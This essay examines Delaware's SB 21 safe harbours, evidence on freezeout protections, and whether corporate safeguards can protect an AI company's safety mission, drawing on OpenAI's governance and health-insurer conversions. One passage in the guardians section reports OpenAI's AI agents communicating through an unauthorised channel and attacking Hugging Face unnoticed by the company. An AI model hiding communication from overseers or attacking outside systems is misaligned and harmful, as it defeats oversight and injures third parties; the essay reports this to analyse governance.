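In Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signs SB21 Strengthening Delaware Corporate Law* (2025), Governor Matt Meyer's office presented SB21 as a way to keep Delaware's oversight of companies predictable and efficient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) reports objections from two shareholders' lawyers. One called the bill a "license to steal from institutional investors and pension funds". The other told legislators that it would shield Meta's controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, from possible liability that investors were then investigating.

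### What judges still examine

The first big challenge to SB 21 involved a deal much like company A's. A shareholder of Clearway Energy alleged that the company had overpaid its majority owner for an interest in a wind project in Idaho. A committee of disinterested directors had approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. The defendants would have faced the fairness test under *Match*, but under SB 21 the committee's approval was enough to avoid it.

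In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the shareholder argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in such cases, and that it could not apply the new rules to deals companies had already made. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. It held that Chancery could still hear the claims and that the legislature was entitled to change the rules for deciding them. It noted that Delaware had long let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

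On past deals, the court thought it "highly questionable" that the shareholder had lost any property, according to Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*. He could still sue, and nobody has a vested right to the law staying the same. The new rules therefore also cover old deals. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes an exception for deals where a lawsuit was already under way by February 17, 2025. The court did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid.

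Six months later a Delaware judge showed that a company can still lose the protection. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) considered the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a vehicle controlled by the investor Martin Franklin, whose son Michael was Whole Earth's chief executive. According to the complaint, which a judge must take as true at this stage, Michael had secretly sent his father's firm a valuation of $9.73 a share when the shares traded at $3.84. The father's vehicle then built a 19.8% stake and offered $4 a share.

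The board appointed a committee of three. It asked Michael to promise in writing to stay out of the sale and suspended him when he refused, but then resumed sending him confidential papers about the sale. The committee kept minutes for two of its twenty meetings. Its bank, which had worked for Martin Franklin, calculated a midpoint value of $7.80 a share, and the committee accepted $4.875. One committee member agreed a consulting contract worth $1.4 million on the day the board approved the merger. Holders of 81% of the eligible shares voted for the merger after the company told them that Michael had received no information about the sale process.

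Will held that the complaint plausibly described a grossly negligent board and a misinformed vote, so neither safe harbour was available at this stage. She still dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors, because Whole Earth's charter protected them from damages for carelessness and nobody alleged that they had acted in bad faith. The claims for breach of duty went ahead only against the chief executive and the director with the consulting contract. Boards that keep ordinary records and follow their own rules should qualify for a safe harbour more easily than this one did.

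### Texas and Nevada

Delaware's competitors offer controllers protection on easier terms. In Nevada, directors and officers owe damages only if they breached their duty through intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so an unfair price alone is not enough. In 2025 the state also narrowed controllers' duties through AB 239, which SMU CGI's *The 2024–2026 state corporate-statute reform cycle* (2026) discusses alongside Delaware's reform. A controller's only duty to the other shareholders is now not to use undue influence to make a director or officer commit such a breach in a deal that benefits the controller at those shareholders' expense. The law presumes that the controller kept to this duty if a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal.

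Texas passed its own law, Senate Bill 29, in May 2025. It covers listed companies and others that opt in. A shareholder who sues a director or officer must overcome a presumption of good faith and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. A company can ask a judge in advance to confirm that the members of a committee are independent, whereas a Delaware board finds out only after someone has sued. It can also set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. Tesla adopted the 3% minimum in 2025, when a stake that size was worth roughly $30 billion.

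A controller has less reason to seek a safe harbour when it faces little legal risk without one. Gooding and colleagues excluded two Nevada freezeouts from their survey of controller buyouts because Nevada law made the MFW procedures less relevant. Both deals had a committee but no minority vote, and the controllers held 41% and 83%. Two deals are weak evidence, but the choice of state also matters for the Nevada entities that Musk used in 2026.

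### Do minorities get more when judges look harder?

The best evidence comes from *Siliconix*, the 2001 ruling that exempted freezeouts by tender offer from the entire fairness test. Subramanian found that minority shareholders' abnormal returns were 20 to 30 percentage points lower in tender offers than in mergers. In Restrepo's sample of 160 freezeouts, the share done as tender offers rose from 20% to 35% after the ruling, which is consistent with controllers wanting the easier test. Abnormal returns in tender offers fell by 29 to 37 percentage points relative to mergers after the ruling, depending on the number of days measured.

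In a nonbinding remark in a 2005 case about the Cox Communications buyout, Strine suggested that judges should treat freezeouts by merger and by tender offer alike, and apply the lenient test only to those with both a committee and a minority vote. Restrepo and Subramanian studied 146 freezeouts from 2001 to 2013 to see whether the remark had any effect, and found that the gap between the two forms disappeared. Tender offers also became less common, and the proportion of mergers with a minority vote rose from 33% to 50%.

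The two studies overlap, so it is possible to follow the average abnormal return from 30 trading days before the announcement to 10 days after it. The first two rows come from Restrepo's study and the last from the study with Subramanian:

| Freezeouts announced | Tender offers | Mergers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to June 2001 | 31% | 23% | +8 |
| June 2001 to June 2005 | 17% | 42% | −25 |
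| After June 2005 | 22% | 19% | +3 |

The gap opened and closed when the theory predicts. But most of the change came from mergers, and the legal test for mergers stayed the same in both years. After 2005, minority shareholders in tender offers earned only 5 points more, while those in mergers earned 23 points less.

Restrepo suggests that new accounting rules in 2002 made it expensive for a company to stay listed, which gave controllers a reason to pay more for a freezeout. If so, returns in tender offers should also have risen after 2001, and *Siliconix* may be why they did not. The conclusion then depends on assuming that returns would have risen without *Siliconix*. The groups are also small, with only 13 tender offers after 2005. Lax review probably cost minority shareholders something, but the estimates of around 30 points are too large to take literally.

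Some scholars doubted that the gap mattered much, even if it was real. According to Restrepo and Subramanian, the law professor Adam Pritchard argued that investors who expect a cheap freezeout will pay less for their shares, so controllers gain only once, when the law changes. Subramanian replied that cheap freezeouts also let controllers complete deals that destroy value. For example, suppose a company has 100 shares, worth 30 each while it is listed but 28 each if it goes private. The controller owns 60 and buys the other 40 for 23 each when the market price is low.

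| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 100 × 28 − 40 × 23 = 1,880 | +80 |
| Minority | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 40 × 23 = 920 | −280 |

The controller gains even though the deal makes the two sides 200 worse off in total. A committee or a court that held the price to 30 would have stopped the deal.

### What changed after MFW

MFW gave controllers a reason to offer the vote, and they responded. Restrepo (2021), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that the proportion of Delaware freezeouts with a minority vote rose from less than 40% before the ruling to more than 80% after it. Committees were already standard. The study's *Supplementary Materials* give the averages for 184 Delaware freezeouts:

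| | 2000 to 2005 | 2005 to 2013 | 2013 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 91 | 51 | 42 |
| With a minority vote | 31% | 49% | 81% |
| With a committee | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| Average premium | 28% | 35% | 34% |
| Completed | 80% | 87% | 79% |

Restrepo compared these with similar deals that MFW did not affect and found no significant change in premiums, abnormal returns, the increase from first to final offer or the chance of completion. The finding on completion weakens the fear that hedge funds would use the extra votes to block deals unless they were paid more.

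It is harder to say whether shareholders came out ahead. They gained a vote, lost a judge's review of the price, and received about the same amount. Restrepo reads this as a sign that the two protections can replace each other. In that case MFW was a success, because prices stayed the same with fewer lawsuits. But the result is also consistent with neither protection having much effect. With 42 deals after the ruling, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and Restrepo calls the findings preliminary.

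The supplementary data are less favorable to MFW. Premiums were highest in deals that had both a committee and a vote and were also subject to entire fairness review, about 12 to 15 percentage points higher than in deals that had only the judge's review. Premiums in deals with both safeguards and no such review were also higher, but not by a statistically significant amount. The combination of all three may not have caused the highest premiums, because controllers who offered the vote before it gave them any advantage in court were probably planning to pay well.

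Restrepo and Subramanian (2026), in *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, report that three Delaware decisions in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally discouraged controllers from offering a minority vote. The proportion of freezeouts with such a vote fell from about 80% to about 45%.

The survey by Gooding and colleagues helps explain why a controller would refuse. It covers 33 buyouts by controllers, each worth at least $100 million, between March 2014 and the end of 2023. Of these, 27 used both safeguards, including 91% of those where the controller owned less than 70% of the company but 64% of those where it owned more. The more a controller owns, the fewer shares an investor needs to block the minority vote alone, falling from 30% of the company when the controller owns 40% to 10% when it owns 80%. A controller may also doubt that many small shareholders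 will vote, or may already be in conflict with a larger one.

Restrepo and Subramanian want to restore the vote, because a committee and a vote together come closest to a deal between unrelated parties. For controllers who fear activists, they propose a majority-of-the-original-minority condition, under which only the minority shareholders from before the deal would decide. A fund could not buy a blocking stake afterwards, and traders who bought after the announcement could not vote a low offer through. Shares that have changed hands are a problem, since their original owners no longer have any stake in the result.

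They also expect SB 21 to bring back minority votes in freezeouts, where controllers still need both a committee and a vote for the safe harbour. In other deals with a controller, a committee alone is now enough. A vote adds a risk that the deal fails, so few controllers are likely to offer one.

### How investors reacted to SB 21

Two groups of researchers used share prices to test whether investors thought the reform would hurt them, and they reached different answers. Khoo and Tallarita compared the 1,000 largest companies incorporated in Delaware with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere, measuring abnormal returns around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. Delaware companies did 1.4% worse, or about $700 billion in market value, after allowing for size, profitability, debt and other traits.

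The losses were larger where a controller had more power. Companies in which one voting block held more than 15% fell 1.5% relative to other Delaware companies, and those with two classes of shares, which usually give founders extra votes, fell 2.3% more than those with one. Investors had reacted little or not at all to *Match* the year before, and Khoo and Tallarita think this suggests they were content with the stricter rules.

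In the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, the economists Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with the others in the index, from the bill's introduction to its signing on March 26. They found no difference over that period, on the days when the bill advanced, taken together, or for companies with two classes of shares.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. A longer period includes more unrelated news. Suppose the gap between the two groups typically moves by 0.5% a day by chance. Over the 27 trading days from February 18 to March 26, chance would typically produce a gap of 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6%, which is enough to hide a real loss of 1.4%. Testing only the days when the bill advanced reduces this problem, but by then investors may have expected it to pass.

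The S&P 500 also contains only very large companies. Khoo and Tallarita's sample includes much smaller ones and probably has more companies with a powerful shareholder, which is where they found the damage. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff did not adjust for differences in risk, size or industry, and they describe their analysis as simple. They did not detect a loss, but there may have been one.

The larger estimate also has a weakness, because it rests on a single date. The S&P 500 peaked on February 19 and fell by about a tenth over the next three weeks, for reasons unrelated to Delaware. If Delaware companies were more exposed to that fall in ways the controls missed, it accounts for some of the 1.4%. The market's fall is a less likely explanation for the pattern across companies, since there is no obvious reason it would hit companies with powerful shareholders hardest. However, many companies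 with two classes of shares are technology companies, which fell further than most.

Prices also reflect only what investors expected controllers to do with their new freedom, and SB 21 is too recent for anyone to have measured what controllers did. Stock returns when companies announce a move to another state are a rough check on how much investors value Delaware's rules. The Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* reports an average abnormal return of −0.22% for 47 such announcements, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

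## Why a safety mission differs from a minority shareholder

The committees, bankers and voters described so far were all protecting money. Someone who expects the same procedures to protect a safety mission has to accept four claims:

1. The safeguards work by recreating the bargaining of an arm's-length deal.
2. Such bargaining needs a party with its own interest, enough information and the power to refuse.
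3. The law can give a mission a party like that.
4. That party can tell whether a deal's terms serve the mission.

### Bargaining protects the people who take part

The claim about bargaining fits most of the evidence. Lynch's committee got a poor price because it could not refuse, and Israeli controllers took less pay once minority shareholders could reject it. But bargaining does not explain everything, because judges also set prices themselves and the fear of a lawsuit restrains some controllers.

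But bargaining protects only the people who take part in it. Suppose A buys a chemical plant from an unrelated company, and both know that A will save money by removing the filters from the chimneys. The price will reflect the saving, so both companies will gain while the neighbours breathe the fumes. A conflicted deal that followed every safeguard could harm the neighbours in the same way.

The harm from an unsafe AI model would also fall mostly on people outside the company, so someone involved in the decision has to care about them and be able to refuse. A special committee in an ordinary company is badly placed to do this, however independent its members are. According to a Delaware ruling in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, the stockholders' best interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end", and directors may consider other people's interests only as a means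 to it.

### Three imaginary deals

Suppose a charity whose mission is to make AI safe owns shares worth 100 in an AI company and can halt the release of any model it considers dangerous. Investors expect this right to cost them 10 in lost profit. There is a 2% chance that the charity will use the right to prevent an accident that would cost the public 5,000, so the right is worth 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 to the public.

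Suppose the investors offer the charity 10 to give up the right. A bank would call that a full price, because no investor would pay more. If the charity's directors think their job is to get a good price, they have done it. But the public has lost protection worth 100, and the charity has only 10 to spend on replacing it. If someone had bargained for the public, there would probably have been no sale, because the investors would not go above 10 and the public's negotiator would want far more.

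Suppose instead that the charity keeps its right to block releases but sells its shares, worth 100, to the company for 60. A bank and any competent committee would object. The company's other shareholders would vote for the deal, because they would gain the 40 that the charity loses. The charity would have less to spend on its mission, but it could still stop a dangerous release.

Finally, suppose an AI company has no charity behind it, and its founding charter forbids it to release a model that fails an outside safety test. Every shareholder, knowing all the facts and under no pressure, votes to delete the rule. The board has no reason to appoint a special committee because no insider is on both sides of a deal, and there is no price for a bank to assess. The minority's vote does not check the controller because both want the same thing.

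| Who would object? | Right to halt releases sold at a full price | Shares sold too cheaply, right kept | All shareholders vote to drop the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's committee, told to get a fair price | No | Yes | No committee |
| Charity's committee, told to protect the mission | Yes | Yes | No committee |
| Bank writing a fairness opinion | No | Yes | No price to assess |
| Company's other shareholders | No, they gain | No, they gain | No, they voted for it |
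| Attorney general | Possibly | Possibly | No charity to supervise |

The usual safeguards work best against the underpriced share sale, which does the public the least harm. A special committee can also catch the sale of the right, but only if its mandate covers more than the price.

### Who may act for a charity

A mission cannot negotiate or sue, so it needs a mission representative, a person or body with legal authority to act for it. For a charity, this is mainly the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

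The leading case on conflicted deals is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity, held 80% of its assets in a 15% stake in the company Alleghany. Fred Kirby chaired Alleghany and ran the Foundation. Tax law required the Foundation to cut its stake to 2% by 1986, so in 1985 it swapped its shares for American Express stock that Alleghany owned.

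The investment bank Merrill Lynch negotiated for Alleghany. The Foundation relied on its long-time lawyer, who had no authority to look for other buyers, and it never obtained a fairness opinion. The bank wanted a discount because the Foundation had to sell, and the lawyer wanted a premium because the swap would save Alleghany tax, but they settled on market prices.

Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap and lost. The judges found it fair and held that conflicted deals should face similar standards at charities and companies. A neutral body, such as a committee of independent directors or a court, can approve such deals. The attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help, who are in the same position as a company's shareholders.

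A court has already applied part of this system to charities. But the judges added that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal in effect ratifies it on the public's behalf. A minority shareholder who does not vote, by contrast, can be counted as voting against the deal.

The attorney general himself argued that it was unfair to make the public depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The judges replied that Delaware law gives him the job of enforcement, and that even a complete ban on conflicted deals would need an enforcer.

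Few others can enforce the mission. Donors to a charity "don't have a lot of recourse to later sue", a tax law scholar told Fortune (2024). Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit $44 million, sued in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission. California's attorney general declined to join the suit because Musk had not shown that this would benefit the public, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2025). In 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict left open whether a founding donor can enforce a mission through a contract with the other founders, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*.

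California's attorney general can do a lot when he chooses to. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists priority for safety among the concessions Rob Bonta won from OpenAI. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to represent the mission. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to businesses with no mission.

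### Who may act for a public benefit corporation

Attorneys general have much less power over a public benefit corporation (PBC) than over a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofit groups, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, unless a crime was involved, they had no direct authority over a PBC board's decision to put profit first.

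That leaves the shareholders. Under the Delaware Code, they must hold 2% of the shares to sue or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, so the threshold is far easier to meet once a company is listed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) put the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, so 2% of OpenAI, which was not listed, was worth about $10 billion. Anthropic is now listed, so a safety group with $2 million of its stock could meet the threshold.

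The group would still be unlikely to win, because judges accept almost any balance struck by informed and disinterested directors. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A company's charter can therefore protect its directors from paying damages for such a failure. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit, more than a decade after Delaware created the form.

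Shareholders who want higher returns have more reason to sue than anyone who wants more caution. Outsiders may not know that something is wrong, because a PBC has to report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its shareholders. Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the PBC doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone outside the company check it.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people outside an AI company who are affected by its products should have ways to contest its decisions, but company law gives them no vote or other way to do so.

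A nonprofit that elects a PBC's directors is in a stronger position, but not as strong as it seems. By default, every director has the same duty to balance profit with the public benefit and other interests, whoever elected them. Not For Private Gain noted that if the nonprofit dismisses a director for putting profit first, the replacement may feel bound to make the same choice. To avoid this, the charter has to put the mission first, as OpenAI's now does for safety and security decisions.

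### Guardians who answer to nobody

A company can also appoint people to look after its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026) call such guardians "agents without principals" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. If minority shareholders choose some of the directors, as Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed, they can replace one who does a poor job, but humanity cannot replace a guardian. A mission to benefit humanity is also too open-ended for a company to write a pay contract that rewards guardians for pursuing it well.

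The usual worry is that guardians will do too little. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal structures. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians can also defeat their own purpose by doing too much.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Lawsuits and boycotts followed. The next year Unilever gave the partner the rights it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the opposite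 of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. They report that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers with the strongest reputations for caution later started rival companies.

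Two cases cannot show how guardians usually behave, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Ben & Jerry's directors had also kept their quarrels with Unilever private for about two decades. But the OpenAI episode resembles *Lynch* in one way. The nonprofit's directors had the legal right to remove Altman, as Lynch's committee had the right to say no, and in both cases the other side could make refusing worse than giving in. OpenAI's employees could take their skills elsewhere, and the board could have done little for safety with an empty company.

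The guardian of a safety mission needs information as well as power. The OpenAI Foundation has a safety committee that can halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the company. From May 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and the company realised that they were behind the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made it public. The committee could not have blocked something the company had not noticed. The agents were also still in testing, so a right to halt releases would not have been enough.

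Most of the people who would have to refuse also have duties to the company. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not on the company's board. Delaware required at least two, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The newer of the two, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so he should at least hear what its directors hear.

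### What money can replace

Even a loyal and well-informed mission representative has to judge whether a deal is good for the mission. That was easy in *Oberly* because the Foundation supported charity in general, and the judges described its business as holding securities and giving away the profits. One portfolio served that purpose as well as another of equal value, so the judgment depended only on whether the price was fair.

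The judges also wrote that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. They may not take any action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals. The directors of a charity that exists to make AI safe might therefore break the law by selling control of an AI company, even at the best available price.

Not For Private Gain (2025) used this passage in an open letter against OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control and kept shares. Its signatories, who included Bebchuk, argued that no sale price could make up for losing control, because no amount of money could now buy the same influence over a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

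OpenAI argued that the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history and bring in capital that the mission needed. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also denied that it had breached a charitable trust.

The case for taking the money is stronger than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. The right to halt one AI company's releases does not stop its rivals, and Fried and Reiter expect them to rush into any profitable business a more cautious company gives up. An endowment can pay for research that makes every company's models safer. The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and it lists reducing AI's risks among its three priority programmes.

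Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit's wealth came from the share of profits it already owned, so it did not have to give up control to be rich. In the end it kept some control and a large stake. The stake creates a problem, because most of the nonprofit's endowment is stock in the company it is supposed to restrain. If halting a release cut the share price by 5%, the nonprofit would have roughly $8 billion less to give away.

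The imaginary charity sold its right for 10. If the chance of the accident is 2%, the right was worth 100 to the public, so the sale is good for the mission only if each unit the charity spends prevents more than 10 units of harm. If the chance is 0.1%, the right was worth only 5, and preventing just over 0.5 units of harm per unit spent would be enough. A plausible disagreement about this one probability changes the value of the right twentyfold, far more than the choice of discount rate changed a company's value.

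Experts cannot narrow this down much. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. But he calls his forecast of when AI could fully automate AI research extremely uncertain, and thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

This uncertainty is a reason to keep the right for now, because the charity can sell it later but probably cannot buy it back. Suppose the right is equally likely to be worth 100 or 5 to the public, and the charity will find out which in a year. Each unit the charity spends prevents 6 units of harm, so spending the sale price of 10 would prevent 60.

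| Net benefit to the public | Right turns out to be worth 100 | Right turns out to be worth 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 60 − 100 = −40 | 60 − 5 = +55 | +7.5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 (keep the right) | +55 (sell it) | +27.5 |

Selling now looks worthwhile on average, but waiting is much better, assuming the investors will make the same offer next year and the company can manage without their money until then. A company racing its rivals for capital may not be able to wait.

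## Health insurers that converted from charities to companies

Charities in American health care have sold control of a business many times, and there are detailed records of these conversions. Grantmakers In Health, an association of foundations, counted more than 134 new foundations created this way over fifteen years, which together held more than $15 billion. The vulnerable interest in these deals was a charitable purpose, providing health care, so they are the nearest precedent for a conflicted deal that threatens an AI company's safety mission.

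Many of those that converted were Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, local insurers that covered nearly one in three Americans and had mostly been nonprofits or owned by their members. In *For-Profit Conversions and Merger Trends Among Blue Cross Blue Shield Health Plans*, Grossman and Strunk date the wave of conversions from the mid-1990s. In a typical deal, managers told the board that the insurer needed to raise money from shareholders, the reason OpenAI later gave for its own restructuring. The managers stood to gain shares, bonuses or bigger jobs. The board, which had no shareholders to answer to, hired consultants and bankers to advise it. A state official then decided whether the deal could go ahead and how much the insurer owed to charity.

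### CareFirst and WellPoint

CareFirst ran the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., and insured about 3.2 million people. ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003) explains that, under Maryland law, CareFirst held its assets in trust for the people of the state. Under its charter, the Maryland plan's mission was to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". In January 2002 CareFirst asked Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, for permission to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, a California insurer, for $1.3 billion. The money would go to foundations in Maryland, Delaware and Washington.

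A 1998 Maryland law allowed Larsen to approve the deal only if he found it in the public interest. He had to reject it if the public would not get fair value for the insurer, or if officers or directors would gain anything from the sale beyond pay for continuing to work for the buyer. He also had to consider how carefully the directors had acted, whether they and their advisers had disclosed conflicts of interest, and whether people could still get affordable care. Unlike the attorney general in *Oberly*, who had to sue, Larsen could stop the deal by withholding his approval.

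Larsen heard more than 100 hours of testimony and obtained more than 85,000 pages of documents and ten expert reports. His findings (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003) show in unusual detail how a charity's board can follow the procedures for a careful sale without taking real care.

The consultancy Accenture had advised CareFirst's board to merge with a neighbour and dominate the region. The obvious partner was Trigon, the Blue Cross plan in Virginia. The board passed over Highmark, a much larger nonprofit in Pennsylvania, partly because Highmark had not converted to a for-profit company. When a lawyer asked CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, whether a third insurer could have supplied enough capital, he replied that "it was about conversion and the money".

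CareFirst then held an auction between Trigon and WellPoint:

| 2001 | WellPoint's bid | Trigon's bid |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| March 19 | $1.25 billion | $1.3 billion |
| April 24 | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

CareFirst's bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, told WellPoint that its bid was too low. Nobody asked Trigon to raise its bid, although its executives testified that they would have paid more. They also said they had been ready to open at $1.4 to $1.5 billion until a CareFirst executive let them know that they could offer less if they gave CareFirst's directors more seats on the combined board. CareFirst's executives denied this, and Larsen could not establish that anyone had made such a trade. But one CareFirst executive admitted that he had wanted the two bids to be close so that the board could choose on other grounds. In notes from April 2001,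 a banker asked how to "go about not choosing the highest bidder".

The board said it had rejected Trigon partly because merging with a neighbouring insurer would eliminate up to 2,000 jobs. William Jews had estimated that figure without any formal analysis, and his own staff expected no job losses. Larsen concluded that the real reasons were more personal. Jews wanted to run the combined company, which Trigon refused. The board also insisted that the buyer pay bonuses to CareFirst's executives. California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK 'Strict Conditions' for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal* reported that these totalled $33 million, including $9 million for Jews. Trigon's negotiator testified that he had called the bonuses "greedy, stupid and illegal", though a CareFirst executive disputed the wording. WellPoint's chief executive also thought the bonuses inappropriate, but testified that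 they were a condition of buying the company.

The directors' lawyers suggested paying bonuses only if the price beat a target set before the bidding, which would at least have rewarded the executives for getting the charity more money. The board did not adopt the suggestion. The lawyers also warned in a memo that a Blue Cross sale in Ohio had run into trouble over $19 million in payments to four executives. The same memo summarised Maryland's law on conversions but left out its ban on insiders taking any of a charity's assets.

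### What the advisers were paid to find

Credit Suisse First Boston negotiated the sale of CareFirst and then wrote the fairness opinion on it. The bank would earn $13 million if the sale closed and about $750,000 if it did not, so about 6% of its fee did not depend on closing, well below the average share that Calomiris and Hitscherich found. It valued CareFirst in three ways and got ranges of $1.01 to $1.2 billion, $1.17 to $1.59 billion and $1.2 to $1.525 billion. The agreed price of $1.3 billion was above the first range and in the lower half of the other two. One director had asked for a valuation before the bidding started, but the board got no formal one until the final bids were in.

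By the time Larsen ruled, WellPoint had raised its price to $1.37 billion. Independent valuations put CareFirst at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly, so the foundations would have received $330 million to $430 million less than those valuations.

An expert law firm told Larsen that fees like the bank's were normal and that courts still let directors rely on opinions from banks paid this way. Larsen thought that this might protect a director from paying damages to shareholders, but that he had to decide a different question, which was whether the bank was the independent expert required by a law protecting the public.

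Accenture had a similar problem. It had designed the merger strategy, and WellPoint had paid it more than $4 million in 2001 for other work. CareFirst still hired it to assess how the sale would affect the community, and the man who had written the strategy wrote the assessment. Meanwhile, a lawyer who had negotiated Jews's employment contract was meeting the bidders at CareFirst's expense, and the board's chairman did not know how involved the lawyer was.

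### The refusal

The strongest argument for the sale came from CareFirst's executives, who said it could not raise enough capital as a nonprofit to stay financially healthy. But the commissioner's financial adviser, Blackstone, found that CareFirst could pay for its own investments, and WellPoint had not promised it any particular amount of capital. In 2002 CareFirst's profits rose 13%, to $104 million.

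In April 2002 Maryland's legislators barred bonuses that depended on the sale closing. CareFirst and WellPoint rewrote the deal the following January, and WellPoint raised its price partly because it no longer had to pay those bonuses. This is good evidence that the bonuses would have come out of the charity's money. The new terms still included a "retention" bonus that William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, would receive even if WellPoint did not keep him.

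Larsen refused the application on March 5, 2003. He found that the price was too low, the auction was flawed and the payments to executives were unlawful. He also found that the directors had barely discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean, and had never examined how either bidder's pricing would affect the people CareFirst insured. ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003) quotes his statement that the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission". WellPoint decided not to appeal, and the Maryland General Assembly ratified the refusal.

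The specific wording of CareFirst's mission helped Larsen. The directors defended their choice of WellPoint by pointing to jobs, the location of the headquarters and other interests that a charity might reasonably care about. Larsen could answer that CareFirst existed to provide insurance at minimum cost, and that saving jobs mattered only if it served that end. He would have found those reasons harder to dismiss if the charter had promised to benefit all of humanity.

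The case also shows a weakness of outside review. Jews testified that CareFirst had been relying on regulators to set the final price, so the board had less reason to bargain hard. Larsen objected that a regulator's valuation cannot show what a determined rival would pay. In 2002 another large insurer, Anthem, agreed to buy Trigon, and analysts saw competition between the two national buyers for Blue Cross plans as a reason for prices to rise.

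### California

A few years earlier, California had dealt with two conversions in which the first offer to charity was far too low. Health Net was the state's second-largest health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors and hospitals. In 1991 its managers proposed to buy it for $108 million, a figure from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The managers would put up $1.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*, and Health Net would pay the rest to a foundation out of its earnings over 15 years.

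The offer was worth less than its $108 million total because most of the money would be paid later. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* describes a first payment of $15 million. If the other $93 million came in equal yearly instalments without interest, the whole offer was worth about $62 million at a discount rate of 10%.

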